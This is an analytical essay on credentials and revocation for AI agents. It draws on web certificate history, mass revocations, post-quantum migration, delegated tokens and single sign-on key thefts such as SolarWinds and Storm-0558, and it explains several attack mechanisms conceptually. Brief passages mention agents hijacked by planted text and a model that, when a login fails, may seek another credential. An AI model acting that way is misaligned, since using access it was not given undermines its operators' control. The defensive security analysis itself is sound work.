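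Cloud and identity vendors such as Microsoft, Amazon and Okta already issue identities to their customers' agents. Cloudflare's position is closer to a browser maker's, because it can block an agent at every site that follows its list, as it did with Perplexity's. A vendor that both issued credentials and ran the filter would have to judge its own conduct. Google is in that position on the web, where it runs both a certificate authority and Chrome, but Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft keep their own lists of trusted authorities and could remove Google's.

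**AI laboratories** write the software that runs many agents, so they could choose which other agents theirs will deal with. But they would then be judging direct competitors. Amazon's suit against Perplexity, in which each company had its own shopping assistant to promote, suggests how easily a company could use a security rule against a competitor.

**Standards bodies** are more neutral but have no means of enforcement. In 2019 the CA/Browser Forum rejected a proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of web certificates from about 27 months to 13. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but most issuers were against. A few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject longer-lived certificates, and the other browser makers followed. The foundation that has managed MCP since Anthropic donated it in December 2025 is limited in the same way. It can publish rules for issuers, but it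 relies on software made by others to reject issuers that break them.

**States** can compel compliance. China has gone furthest, with a seven-document series called *Agent Interconnection*, released on 26 June 2026. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that a registration service provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the provider can later suspend, reactivate or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. The ministry does not explain there who appoints these providers or how one could lose its position. On the web, root programs settle both matters.

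For now the documents are guidance. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from the office that represents European standards bodies in China, reports that officials plan to make the identity code mandatory after pilots, and that foreign agents might then need one to operate in China. The first pilot group dates from December 2025 and included Huawei, Tsinghua University and China Telecom, according to 马 (2026), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*. The plan that the national standards committee, 国家标准委 (2026), sent to ministries includes a separate mandatory standard on the security of agent applications. None of this needs the consent that Passport failed to win, which is the kind of case Kobielus had in mind.

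### Central enforcement and its dangers

Entrust's record is a good argument for a strong central enforcer. Outsiders had documented its failures for years, but it remained a trusted issuer until someone with the power to remove it lost patience. Without the threat of removal, an issuer has little reason to spend money on careful checks, because the site owner who pays for the certificate suffers no more from bad checks than anyone else.

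Browser makers have also protected people from governments. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a state root certificate that would have let officials read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject it, which no government could have done.

A few companies, nearly all American, decide which issuers browsers trust. Their decisions bind everyone, and there is no court of appeal. Governments have begun to push back. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from issuers that member states approve. Hundreds of researchers had warned that it might force browsers to trust issuers they had reason to remove. Russia set up its own authority in 2022 after foreign issuers stopped serving some Russian sites. Yandex's browser accepts that authority, but Chrome does not.

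Concentrated power is easier to tolerate when the enforcer's power is limited. Google lets organisations override its decisions on their own computers, and its removals do not affect Chrome on iPhones, where Google says Apple's policies prevent it from using its own list of trusted issuers. Google also publishes its reasons, and anyone can read the incident reports behind them. An agent registry run by a card network or a ministry could copy these practices, but the web's issuers and browser makers took about fifteen years to develop them.

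### What agents lack

Four or five browsers carry most web traffic, check every site's certificate and update themselves within weeks, so a single decision about which issuers to trust reaches billions of people. Agent credentials have no equivalent to the browser, because the hotel, bank or shop that receives one must check it, and each runs different software with its own list of acceptable issuers.

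Services that accept agents also have less incentive than browser makers to reject careless issuers. Microsoft worried in 2011 about being slower than its competitors to reject DigiNotar, because its users would bear the risk. A hotel that rejects a careless issuer loses the bookings of every agent with that issuer's credentials to its competitors, so each hotel does better if someone else acts first. The survival of careless issuers is therefore a worse problem for agents than it now is for websites, at least until a payment network, a traffic filter or a state rejects bad issuers on behalf of many services at once. Even then, an issuer that supplied a third of all agents would be as hard to remove as Symantec was.

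Dependence on one issuer is a problem for agents too. Dutch officials and lawyers spent months replacing their credentials. Software can fetch a new one in seconds, but that helps only if the services an agent uses already accept a second issuer. An operator with 4,000 agents registered with one vendor may also have to set up their permissions again under new names. Agents face the harder part of the Dutch problem as well, because their connections run between machines and nobody is there to resolve a failure by telephone.

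The reluctance that caused Passport to fail will probably recur among companies. A bank has no more reason to let an AI laboratory stand between it and its customers' agents than eBay had to let Microsoft stand between it and its users. A single worldwide issuer is therefore unlikely. Several competing registries are more likely, and each would need someone to police it. In a country whose government makes one scheme compulsory, however, businesses and their agents will have to use it even if they distrust the issuers.

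## Cancelling credentials and replacing them in bulk

Most certificate problems involve a sound issuer and one bad credential. For example, a thief copies a site's private key, a company sells its domain, or a clerk approves the wrong request. The issuer can revoke the certificate, but this doesn't change the file or invalidate its signature. Anyone with the private key can keep using the certificate, so a relying party has to learn of the cancellation from another source.

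### Revocation lists and status checks

A certificate revocation list is a signed file containing the serial numbers of the certificates an authority has cancelled, so it grows with every cancellation. A browser can download the list and check it for the serial number of a site's certificate. Korzhitskii (2021), in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, explains that authorities must publish a new list at least every seven days.

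The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) avoids the long download. The browser sends one serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". Investigators used these requests to estimate how many people had received DigiNotar's false Google certificate. Under the rules Korzhitskii describes, each answer is valid for eight hours to ten days. An attacker can therefore save a "good" answer and keep presenting it for up to ten days after the authority cancels the certificate.

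*Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (Chuat, Abdou and colleagues, 2019) points out that each check also slows the page and reveals to the authority which site the person is visiting. Stapling avoids both problems by having the site fetch the signed answer itself and send it with its certificate. But an impostor with a stolen key can leave the answer out, and the browser can't detect that one was required. A certificate can carry a "must-staple" mark to signal this, but few site owners ever used it.

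### Why browsers accepted unanswered checks

When a browser checks whether a certificate has been cancelled and the authority's server doesn't reply, the browser can either block the page or load it anyway. Most browsers loaded the page, because blocking it would have turned a fault at one authority into an outage at every site it had certified, and users would have blamed the browser.

That made the check useless against the attacker it was meant to stop. A thief with a stolen key usually has to control the victim's connection to pose as the site, and can then also block the status check. Chuat and colleagues treat loading the page after a failed check as equivalent to not checking. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could also defeat the check by forging a "try later" reply, because error messages were unsigned.

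Google's Chrome stopped making most of these checks in 2012 and relied instead on a short list of urgent cancellations that Google sent out with its updates. Yabing Liu and colleagues found in 2015 that this list covered 0.35% of all cancellations, and that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked at all. In 2025 Firefox began downloading a compressed list of nearly all cancellations, which uses about 300 kilobytes a day. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, shut down its status servers the same year, mainly to protect users' privacy.

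### After Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on a large share of web servers. To test a connection, one computer could send another a short message and state its length, and the other would send the message back. OpenSSL did not check the length. Someone who sent one byte and gave its length as 64 kilobytes also got back whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which could include the private key. Ordinary server logs showed no trace of the attack, so owners had to assume that someone had stolen their keys.

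To be safe, a site's owner had to install the corrected software, generate a new key, obtain a new certificate and have the authority cancel the old one. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues found that only 10% of sites still vulnerable two days after the disclosure replaced their certificates within the next month. Of those that did, 14% kept the same private key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that after three weeks, owners had not replaced 73% of the certificates at risk, and authorities had not cancelled 87%. Unless the authority cancelled the old certificate, a thief could use the old key until the certificate expired, which could be years away.

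Revocation lists worked poorly when owners did cancel certificates in bulk. When Cloudflare replaced its customers' certificates, one authority's list grew from about 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes, and every program that checked the list had to download it.

Certificate authorities normally revoke few certificates. Korzhitskii tracked 49 million certificates that expired in March 2020 and found that authorities had revoked 2.18% of them. Most of the revocations came from a single incident at Let's Encrypt. Without that incident, the rate was 0.35% at Let's Encrypt and 1.5% at other authorities. Some records were also unreliable, because the servers of 13 authorities changed the status of 589 revoked certificates back to "good" after the certificates expired.

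### Shorter lifetimes

A browser can always check an expiry date, because the date is in the certificate and the browser has a clock. This is a large part of why the CA/Browser Forum has repeatedly shortened certificate lifetimes. Its first rules allowed 60 months, *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the limit to 825 days, and pressure from browser makers brought it down to 398 days in 2020.

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set the current schedule for shortening certificate lifetimes. All four browser makers and 25 of the 30 issuers voted for it, and the other five issuers abstained. The maximum lifetime is 200 days for certificates issued from 15 March 2026, 100 days from 15 March 2027 and 47 days from 15 March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*).

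The ballot's main argument is that a certificate records what was true on the day the authority issued it. A company may later sell its domain or lose its key, so an older certificate is more likely to be wrong. Authorities may also reuse an earlier check that a customer controls a domain. In July 2026 the limit on such reuse was 200 days (CA/Browser Forum, 2026), so someone who has sold a domain might still obtain a new certificate for it months later. The limit will fall to 10 days by 2029.

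The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained because it thought cutting certificate lifetimes from 100 to 47 days was "too drastic". According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA feared that owners who failed to automate renewal would give up encryption. Browsers show a much more alarming warning for an expired certificate than for a site with no encryption, so a badly run site could look safer unencrypted. The long schedule gives these owners more time, but it doesn't remove their incentive to drop encryption.

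Even a 47-day certificate leaves a thief plenty of time. If the theft happens at a random point in a certificate's life, the thief has half of that life left on average, which is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and more than three weeks for a 47-day one.

### How long a stolen credential works

A stolen credential works until it expires or services start rejecting it. If L is its remaining life when it is stolen, D is the time it takes to detect the theft, and C is the time the cancellation takes to reach the services that accept the credential, the thief can use it for L or D + C, whichever is shorter.

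Suppose a thief steals an agent's one-hour access token just after the agent receives it, and uses it to take 60 actions a minute. If nobody notices, the thief can take up to 3,600 actions before the token expires. If the operator notices and cancels the token after ten minutes, and the cancellation takes five more minutes to reach every service, the thief can take up to 900.

| Credential's lifetime | Actions if nobody notices | Actions if services reject it after 15 minutes |
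|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 300 | 300 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 900 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 900 |
| 47 days | 4,060,800 | 900 |

Revoking a five-minute token adds nothing, because the token expires before anyone can react. Revocation can greatly shorten the exposure from a one-day token, but only if services check for it. Many services verify a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires.

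The rule also assumes that the thief can't renew the credential. OAuth often gives an app a second, longer-lived token for fetching new access tokens. A thief who has that token can keep getting access until somebody cancels it, however quickly the access tokens expire. Chuat and colleagues describe a similar gap on the web, where a browser can resume an earlier connection without fully rechecking the certificate, so access may outlast the credential that allowed it.

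### Estonia's weak chips

An issuer sometimes has to replace hundreds of thousands of credentials that look sound and that nobody has yet attacked. On 30 August 2017, researchers told Estonia, a country of 1.3 million people, that they could work out the private keys on about 750,000 of its ID cards.

The fault was in software from the German chip maker Infineon. The two secret primes behind an RSA key should be as random as possible. To save time, the chip built each prime p with the formula p = k × M + (65537^a mod M), where M was a fixed product of small primes and only k and a were random. If M were 30, for example, every prime from the chip would leave a remainder of 1, 17, 19 or 23 when divided by 30, whereas ordinary large primes can leave any of eight remainders. In the real cards, M was about 971 bits long and each prime was 1,024 bits, which left far less to guess. The researchers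 estimated that finding one card's key would cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. The public key showed the same pattern, so an attacker could identify a weak card almost instantly.

Estonia closed its public directory of keys and announced the problem within a week. It left the cards working because doctors used them to sign prescriptions, companies used them to file taxes, and no one had yet published the attack method. Engineers prepared an update that replaced the RSA keys with elliptic-curve keys, which the same chip could generate safely. After the researchers published the method, the government suspended the old certificates on the night of 3 November. Cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to install the update, either at home with a card reader or at a police office. In the first days the state gave priority to doctors and officials.

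Estonia managed this in about two months because it had a single issuer with a record of every card and could replace the keys remotely. Many people also had a second credential, a key on their phone's SIM card, which the fault did not affect. Countries that had to hand out new cards would have needed much longer.

### DigiCert's 24 hours

Website owners had far less time in July 2024, when DigiCert found a mistake in how it checked that customers controlled their domains. A customer could prove control by adding a DNS record containing a random code from DigiCert. With one method, the code had to begin with an underscore so that it could not match a name that a site lets its users create. Some of DigiCert's systems had left out the underscore since 2019. Nobody was known to have exploited this, and an accidental match was practically impossible, but industry rules require authorities to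 cancel a certificate within 24 hours if its domain check was unreliable.

On 29 July DigiCert told 6,807 customers that it would cancel 83,267 certificates the next day. One customer, Alegeus, which runs payment systems for health benefits, obtained a federal court order in Utah barring DigiCert from cancelling its certificates for a week. DigiCert then gave other customers with critical systems until 3 August if they asked for more time.

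The rules require customers to accept immediate cancellation in their contracts, so in principle Alegeus had agreed to it. The company still had a practical argument, since cutting off health payments would have done more harm than a missing underscore. But if courts regularly granted orders blocking cancellation, an authority could no longer promise browser makers that it would cancel bad certificates on time. The order protected one customer with good lawyers, while thousands of others had to install new certificates overnight.

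Let's Encrypt had faced the same choice in 2020, when a bug made it skip a final check of the record in which a domain owner lists who may issue its certificates. It announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates, but revoked only 1.7 million, because many sites had not replaced theirs and would have stopped working. In Taiwan, government certificates stayed in use past the five days that the rules allow for less serious faults. The CA/Browser Forum conceded in its 2025 ballot that the duty to revoke within 24 hours implies that owners can replace any certificate within a day, and that they have not always done so.

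Certificate authorities are tempted to delay cancellations because cancelling on time breaks customers' websites that day, while browser makers penalize delay only later, if at all. Short certificate lifetimes weaken this temptation because they force owners to automate renewal, and software that fetches a new certificate every few weeks can usually fetch a replacement the same day.

### The move to new cryptography

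If an algorithm becomes weak, replacing certificates doesn't help unless the new ones use a different algorithm. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged industry to upgrade quickly.

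Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

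Neither the government nor the companies have named the weak algorithms. The NSA's accompanying advice tells operators to find and list certain algorithms. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this advice that 256-bit elliptic curves, which much of the internet uses for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier advice already preferred larger keys, so the new list doesn't require a new attack. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he trusts that one such curve, P-256, is broken, though cryptographers use that word for attacks that may still be impractical. This evidence is suggestive but far from confirmation.

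Many agent credentials depend on these curves. Cloudflare, for example, accepts Web Bot Auth requests signed with Ed25519, which uses a 256-bit curve. If Valsorda is right and the attack becomes affordable, a thief could compute an agent's private key from the public key on the developer's website and sign as the agent, without breaking into anything. Short certificate lifetimes would help little if the issuer's key were also weak, because the thief could sign himself a new certificate every hour. Services would have to stop accepting the old algorithm.

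Post-quantum signatures are also larger. An Ed25519 signature is 64 bytes long, while the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main new signature standard, needs 2,420. An agent that signs 3,600 requests an hour would send about 8.7 megabytes of signatures in that time instead of 230 kilobytes. Most services can handle this, but some software limits the size of the web request headers that carry signatures.

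Official timetables for moving to quantum-resistant cryptography are changing quickly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the exchange of encryption keys on their most important systems, until 2031 to replace signatures there, and until 2035 to finish. But *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says the order moved the final deadline from 2035 to 2030. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach in October. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move, and it plans to publish a faster schedule for retiring the old algorithms.

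Soghoian worries that panic will produce a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, concerns a separate set of results that the panel does not consider a present danger to the new standards. The assessment's advice to build systems so that operators can swap algorithms quickly applies here too. Estonia could do so in 2017 because its cards already supported a second type of key. Its replacements used a 384-bit curve, a size that the NSA permits for now.

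### Cancelling a chain of agents

A customer who cancels her booking agent expects everything it has started to stop too. Suppose the agent has passed parts of her permission to sub-agents for flights, hotels and payment. If the agent and its three sub-agents each hold a one-hour token and take 60 actions a minute, they can take up to 14,400 actions in the hour after she cancels, unless services check for cancellation.

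Sub-agents may keep their access for more than an hour after a customer cancels, even if each token lasts only one hour. RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for token exchange, treats each exchange as a one-time event and leaves implementers to decide whether cancelling a token also cancels those derived from it. Suppose each exchange happens at a different company, whose server checks only the signature and expiry time, and the customer cancels just after the booking agent gets its token. In the 59th minute, the booking agent can still exchange that token for a new one-hour token, which it gives to the hotel sub-agent. The sub-agent can do the same 59 minutes later for a helper of its own, whose token expires almost three hours after the customer cancelled. If each token lasts L and the chain has n agents, the delay can approach n × L.

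Issuers can prevent this by never letting a derived token outlast the one it came from, so that every token in the chain expires within the first hour. A job that lasts all day must then keep renewing its permission from the first issuer, and the whole chain stops if that issuer is unavailable. Alternatively, issuers can give every token in the chain the same grant number and have each service check with the issuer that the grant is still active before acting. This brings back the OCSP problem, because each service must decide what to do when the issuer doesn't answer.

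Issuing a credential for every task creates a similar dependence. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* proposes that an agent prove what software it is running, and where, at the start of each job and then receive a credential that expires when the job ends. A reader, Mark Novak, replied that the service checking this proof would probably have to be available 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year. Few companies run anything that reliable. An operator could accept more downtime by letting agents wait and retry, which is tolerable for a hotel search but not for controlling a hospital's pumps.

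Cancellation also can't undo what the agents have already done. If the hotel sub-agent has paid for a non-refundable room, revoking its token won't return the customer's money. Holding irreversible actions for a few minutes, or capping the total amount that a grant allows, would limit this loss even if nobody detects the problem in time to cancel anything.

### Where short lifetimes help agents

Failed status checks are less of a problem for agents that use short-lived credentials. Browser makers let pages load when a check could not be completed because a person was waiting and certificates lasted for months or years. An agent's software can fetch a new token every few minutes, and a service can reject an expired one. If the service needs to ask the issuer about a payment, it can make the agent wait. None of this helps the many agents that still run on API keys with no expiry date.

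Replacing credentials in bulk is also easier for agents, as long as only the keys or certificates have to change. Some owners who struggled to meet DigiCert's deadline installed certificates by hand, while an agent's operator can automate the work. Replacing an algorithm is harder, because every service that accepts the agent must support the new one before the operator can drop the old one. Agents face this problem too, and no single issuer can solve it for them as Estonia did for its cards.

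Credential theft is more dangerous with AI agents in one respect, because an agent can do more damage in an hour than a thief at a keyboard. Short credential lifetimes limit the loss only if the thief can't renew. Someone who has copied an agent and its long-term key can request new tokens as easily as the original agent can, unless the key is locked in hardware or the issuer checks which machine the request comes from. Short lifetimes also don't stop an agent that has been hijacked by planted text, because it is still the rightful holder and keeps receiving new tokens.

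Delegated authority is harder to cancel for agents than for websites. A website owner may share a key with a few contractors, but an agent can create sub-agents at several companies within a minute, and the customer may not know these sub-agents exist.

Automatic renewal also makes abandoned agents a bigger problem. A forgotten website's certificate eventually expires if its owner renews it by hand. An agent's software can renew its credentials every hour for years after the employee who set it up has left, and the agent will keep all the access she gave it. Issuers could require a named person to confirm every few months that the agent is still needed, and let its credentials lapse if nobody does. Some useful agents would stop working while their owners were on holiday, but that is easier to notice and fix than an abandoned agent with access to the payroll.

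## Single sign-on and the keys behind it

To cut off a forgotten agent, its operator has to find every service that still accepts it. Single sign-on makes this easier because the services leave login to one identity provider, and closing an account there stops new logins at all of them. But the services accept whatever the provider signs, so anyone who steals the provider's private key can log in to any of them as any user.

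### One login, step by step

Suppose a nurse opens her hospital's rota site, which an outside company runs. The site has no password for her, so it redirects her browser to the hospital's identity provider, sending its identifier and a new random number called a nonce. The provider asks for her password and a tap on her phone, or skips this if she has already logged in that morning. It then sends her browser back with a code that works only once. The site's server passes the code to the provider over a direct connection, proves that it is the rota site, and receives an ID token.

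The token is a short signed text that lists its issuer (the hospital's provider), its subject (the nurse), its audience (the rota site), its expiry time and the nonce. SAML, an older protocol that many companies still use, puts similar facts into a signed document called an assertion.

Before letting the nurse in, the rota site has to check the token:

1. The signature matches one of the public keys that the provider publishes.
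2. The issuer is the provider that the site expects for this hospital, and the key belongs to that issuer. If the site served ten hospitals and skipped this check, one hospital's provider could vouch for another's staff.
3. The audience is the rota site. Otherwise the owner of a quiz site that the nurse also uses could take the token she brought there and present it to the rota site.
4. The token has not expired, and its nonce is the one the site sent for this login.

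The site then finds the nurse's record by the fixed identifier in the token. When services looked up users by email address instead, the buyer of a failed startup's domain could log in to the startup's old accounts.

These checks prove that someone with the provider's private key signed a token for this site. They don't prove that the nurse logged in.

### Stolen signing keys

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in an update to Orion, a network management program from SolarWinds. The US government later attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service. About 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the intruders chose a much smaller number to explore further. Some of these ran identity providers on their own servers. There the intruders stole the private key that signed SAML assertions and used it to forge assertions for any employee whose mail or files they wanted.

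Microsoft's cloud accepted the forgeries because they passed every check. Asking employees to confirm logins on their phones didn't help, because the assertion itself records whether they did. Changing an employee's password didn't help either. The best evidence of forgery was a login in the cloud service's logs with no matching record of an assertion issued by the company's provider.

FireEye, a security company and itself a victim, uncovered the campaign. Its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, and the employee said the phone belonged to somebody else.

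Three years later a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, used a single key to break into government email. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that examined major incidents for the US government, traces the key to 2016, when Microsoft created it to sign logins for consumer accounts such as Hotmail. Microsoft planned to retire the key in March 2021 but didn't. Its engineers replaced consumer keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active.

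A consumer key should not have worked for government mail, because Microsoft ran separate login systems for consumers and organisations. But customers had asked for one address that listed both systems' public keys, and Microsoft set it up without properly updating the software that checked tokens. The mail service therefore didn't distinguish between the two systems' keys, and it accepted valid signatures made with a key from the wrong issuer. This let the thieves open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

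The US State Department noticed the intrusion through a rule its analysts had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which compared the programs opening each mailbox with the programs that usually did. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft sold only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or infected devices, so British investigators spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft took ten days to discover that someone was forging tokens.

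Microsoft never established how the thieves got the key. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon found that it had no evidence of such a file, but did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board called the intrusion preventable and said that automatically replacing old keys would have made the stolen one useless by 2023.

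### Genuine tokens that worked for the wrong accounts

A login system can fail even when the provider's key is safe. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider for organisations. Each organisation has its own directory, called a tenant. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Microsoft's services used an internal type of token to act for users when communicating with one another. An old interface to the directories accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could act as the chief administrator of another tenant.

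These internal tokens lasted 24 hours and could not be revoked before they expired. A victim would have had no log of the tokens being issued or used to read the directory. Changes were usually logged, but as if a genuine administrator had made them. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it and found no sign that anyone had abused it. That finding rests on Microsoft's internal records, since customers had almost none to check. Microsoft correctly told customers in its notice that they didn't need to do anything, but it didn't mention that an outsider could have taken over their whole organisation. SecurityWeek argues that such a notice disguises how serious the threat was.

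Facebook made a more basic mistake by issuing tokens to the wrong people. Its "View As" feature let users see how their profile looked to someone else. From July 2017, a fault in a video uploader on that page created an access token for the other person and put it where the user could copy it. Attackers used an automated program to collect these tokens, moving from each user's account to their friends' accounts. Checking the tokens would not have caught this, because Facebook had issued them and they were valid.

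Many other websites let people log in with Facebook, so the thefts also put accounts on those sites at risk. Facebook reset the tokens and later said it had found no evidence that attackers had used them on other sites. But resetting a token at Facebook does not necessarily end a session already open on another site, and each site had to deal with those sessions itself.

| Incident | What failed | Number affected | Time to detection | Who noticed |
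|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Thieves copied victims' own signing keys | Nine US agencies and about 100 companies in the whole campaign, a minority of them through forged assertions | About nine months after the first infected update | FireEye, a victim |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | A mail service accepted a key from the wrong issuer | 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts | One month | The State Department, a victim |
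| Entra ID, 2025 | An interface did not properly check the tenant | No known victims; nearly every tenant was exposed | Unknown, as the flaw's age is not public | Mollema, an outside researcher |
| Facebook, 2018 | The provider issued tokens for the wrong person | About 30 million accounts | 11 days after unusual activity began; the fault was 14 months old | Facebook |

The two thefts also differed in how many organisations one stolen key exposed. The SolarWinds intruders had to break into each victim's network separately, because each victim ran its own identity provider with its own key. Storm-0558 needed only one key for all 22 organisations, and could have used it on thousands more. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that large providers give each customer a separate signing key. This limits the damage from one stolen key, though it helps less if the keys are all stored together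 and a thief gets access to them.

### When the provider stops working

It is good practice to replace signing keys often, but a mistake can lock everyone out. On 15 March 2021, users around the world began having trouble logging in to Microsoft's services and to other companies' applications that relied on Azure Active Directory (now Entra ID). Microsoft's *Notification* (2021) dates the end of the disruption to the following morning, more than 14 hours later, and gives the preliminary cause as an error in rotating keys. According to iTnews' *Wrongly removed key caused Azure Active Directory outage*, staff had marked one key to be kept during a complicated migration, but because of a bug the system ignored the mark and deleted the key. Services could no longer verify logins signed with the matching private key. The Cyber Safety Review Board does not say whether this was the outage after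 which Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer keys.

A second outage affected software that logs in without a person. Programs in Microsoft's cloud can use "managed identities", accounts whose credentials the cloud supplies automatically. On 2 February 2026, a routine security job wrongly blocked access to files that new virtual machines needed. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that when engineers restored access, the work that had built up over a little more than four hours arrived in a burst and overloaded the service that issues managed identity tokens in the eastern United States. Software then sent the failed requests to the western region and overloaded the service there too.

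Engineers added capacity twice, but repeated requests from other programs used it up each time. They then removed all traffic, let the service recover, and brought the traffic back gradually. Software in the two regions had trouble getting tokens for about six hours. The affected products included Copilot Studio, which companies use to build AI agents. Microsoft told customers they could not have avoided the disruption.

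Some providers and services keep a second way to log in. Virtualization Review (2026) describes a backup system for Entra ID that Microsoft introduced in 2021, which has its own infrastructure and network paths and stores data from earlier logins. When customers of the monitoring company Splunk could not log in through Entra ID in January 2026, Splunk's *SSO Authentication Issues with Azure Entra ID* (2026) advised them to use a local administrator account with its own password. Keeping such an account for emergencies is sensible, but it still works after an administrator's account at the identity provider is disabled, so a dismissed administrator who remembers the password can still log in.

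### Why single sign-on is still worth having

The alternative, a separate password at every service, also has a poor record. In 2024 thieves used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a company that stores business data. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, notified about 165 organisations that they might be affected. The compromised accounts did not require a second proof of identity, and some of the passwords were years old. A company that had sent these logins through a sign-on provider that also checked for a phone or hardware key would have blocked the thieves.

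Suppose a company uses 50 services, and a thief has an independent 2% chance of getting into each one every year. On average the company loses one service a year, and the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If it moves the logins for all 50 to a single sign-on provider with a 0.5% yearly chance of a break-in, the average loss falls to a quarter of a service a year, but a break-in exposes all 50 services at once. A small company would usually be right to accept that trade. A foreign ministry might not, because its attackers are willing to spend years on a single key.

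Central control also helps when an employee leaves, since the company closes one account instead of searching 50 services. The provider sees every login, so its staff can notice an account logging in from two countries within an hour. Centralization also let Microsoft fix the Entra ID flaw quickly for every customer, without waiting for thousands of administrators to install an update.

South recommends extending these benefits to agents. A company would create an account for each agent in its directory, name an owner, and use SCIM, the standard for managing accounts across systems, to delete the agent from every connected service when its work ends. Administrators could also decide centrally which tools the agent may use, so employees would not have to approve each one.

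This works only if agents have their own accounts. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) includes members' reports of private equity firms whose AI assistants read email and company documents while logged in as one of the partners. If the assistant misbehaves, the firm can stop it centrally only by locking the partner out as well.

### A fleet with one provider

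A company that enrols 4,000 agents with one identity provider can disable them all at once, but anyone who steals the provider's signing key can impersonate any of them. The agents may keep running normally, with no sign on their side that someone else is using their identities.

The State Department caught Storm-0558 because programs normally opened mailboxes in a regular pattern, but agents behave less regularly. The OpenID Foundation points out that request limits and alarms for odd behaviour are designed for credentials that each belong to one user with steady habits. Matching records would work better. Every few minutes, software can compare the tokens the provider issued with the tokens each service accepted, and any token that was accepted but never issued is a forgery. This is possible only if the services share their logs with the agents' operator.

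An outage at the provider affects the whole fleet too, and short-lived tokens make this worse. Suppose the provider fails for six hours and each agent renews its token only when it expires. If tokens last a day, a quarter of the agents stop before the provider recovers, and the company loses about 3,000 of the 24,000 hours its agents would have worked. If tokens last an hour, every agent stops within the first hour, and the loss is about 22,000 hours. Cutting the lifetime to five minutes adds only about 1,800 hours to the loss. An operator who already uses one-hour tokens therefore loses little by moving to five-minute ones, and a stolen token expires much sooner.

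Agents can also prolong the outage. If 4,000 agents each retry once a second, the provider receives 14.4 million requests an hour while it is trying to recover. If each agent instead waits one second after the first failure and doubles the wait after each later one, it tries only 12 times in the first hour, and the total falls to 48,000. The waits should also vary at random so that the agents don't all return at the same moment. Operators should build these delays into the software around the model, because a model that decides how to handle a failed login may simply try again or look for another credential.

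### Logging in across companies

One identity provider is enough while agents stay inside one company. When a bank's agent contacts a hotel, the hotel has to decide whether to trust the bank's provider. Companies mostly handle this with lists of approved partners and keys that staff exchange by hand. Two proposals would automate parts of this process.

OpenID Federation lets a service decide which issuers to trust. The bank publishes a signed statement containing its public keys and the name of an organisation that vouches for it, such as a banking association. The association signs a statement confirming the bank's keys, and a third body, called a trust anchor, does the same for the association. The hotel starts with only the anchor's key, checks each signature from the anchor down to the bank, and accepts the bank's provider if they are all valid. Each statement has an expiry date, so the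 association can expel a bank by not renewing the statement it signed for that bank. Italy has adopted the method for its national login schemes.

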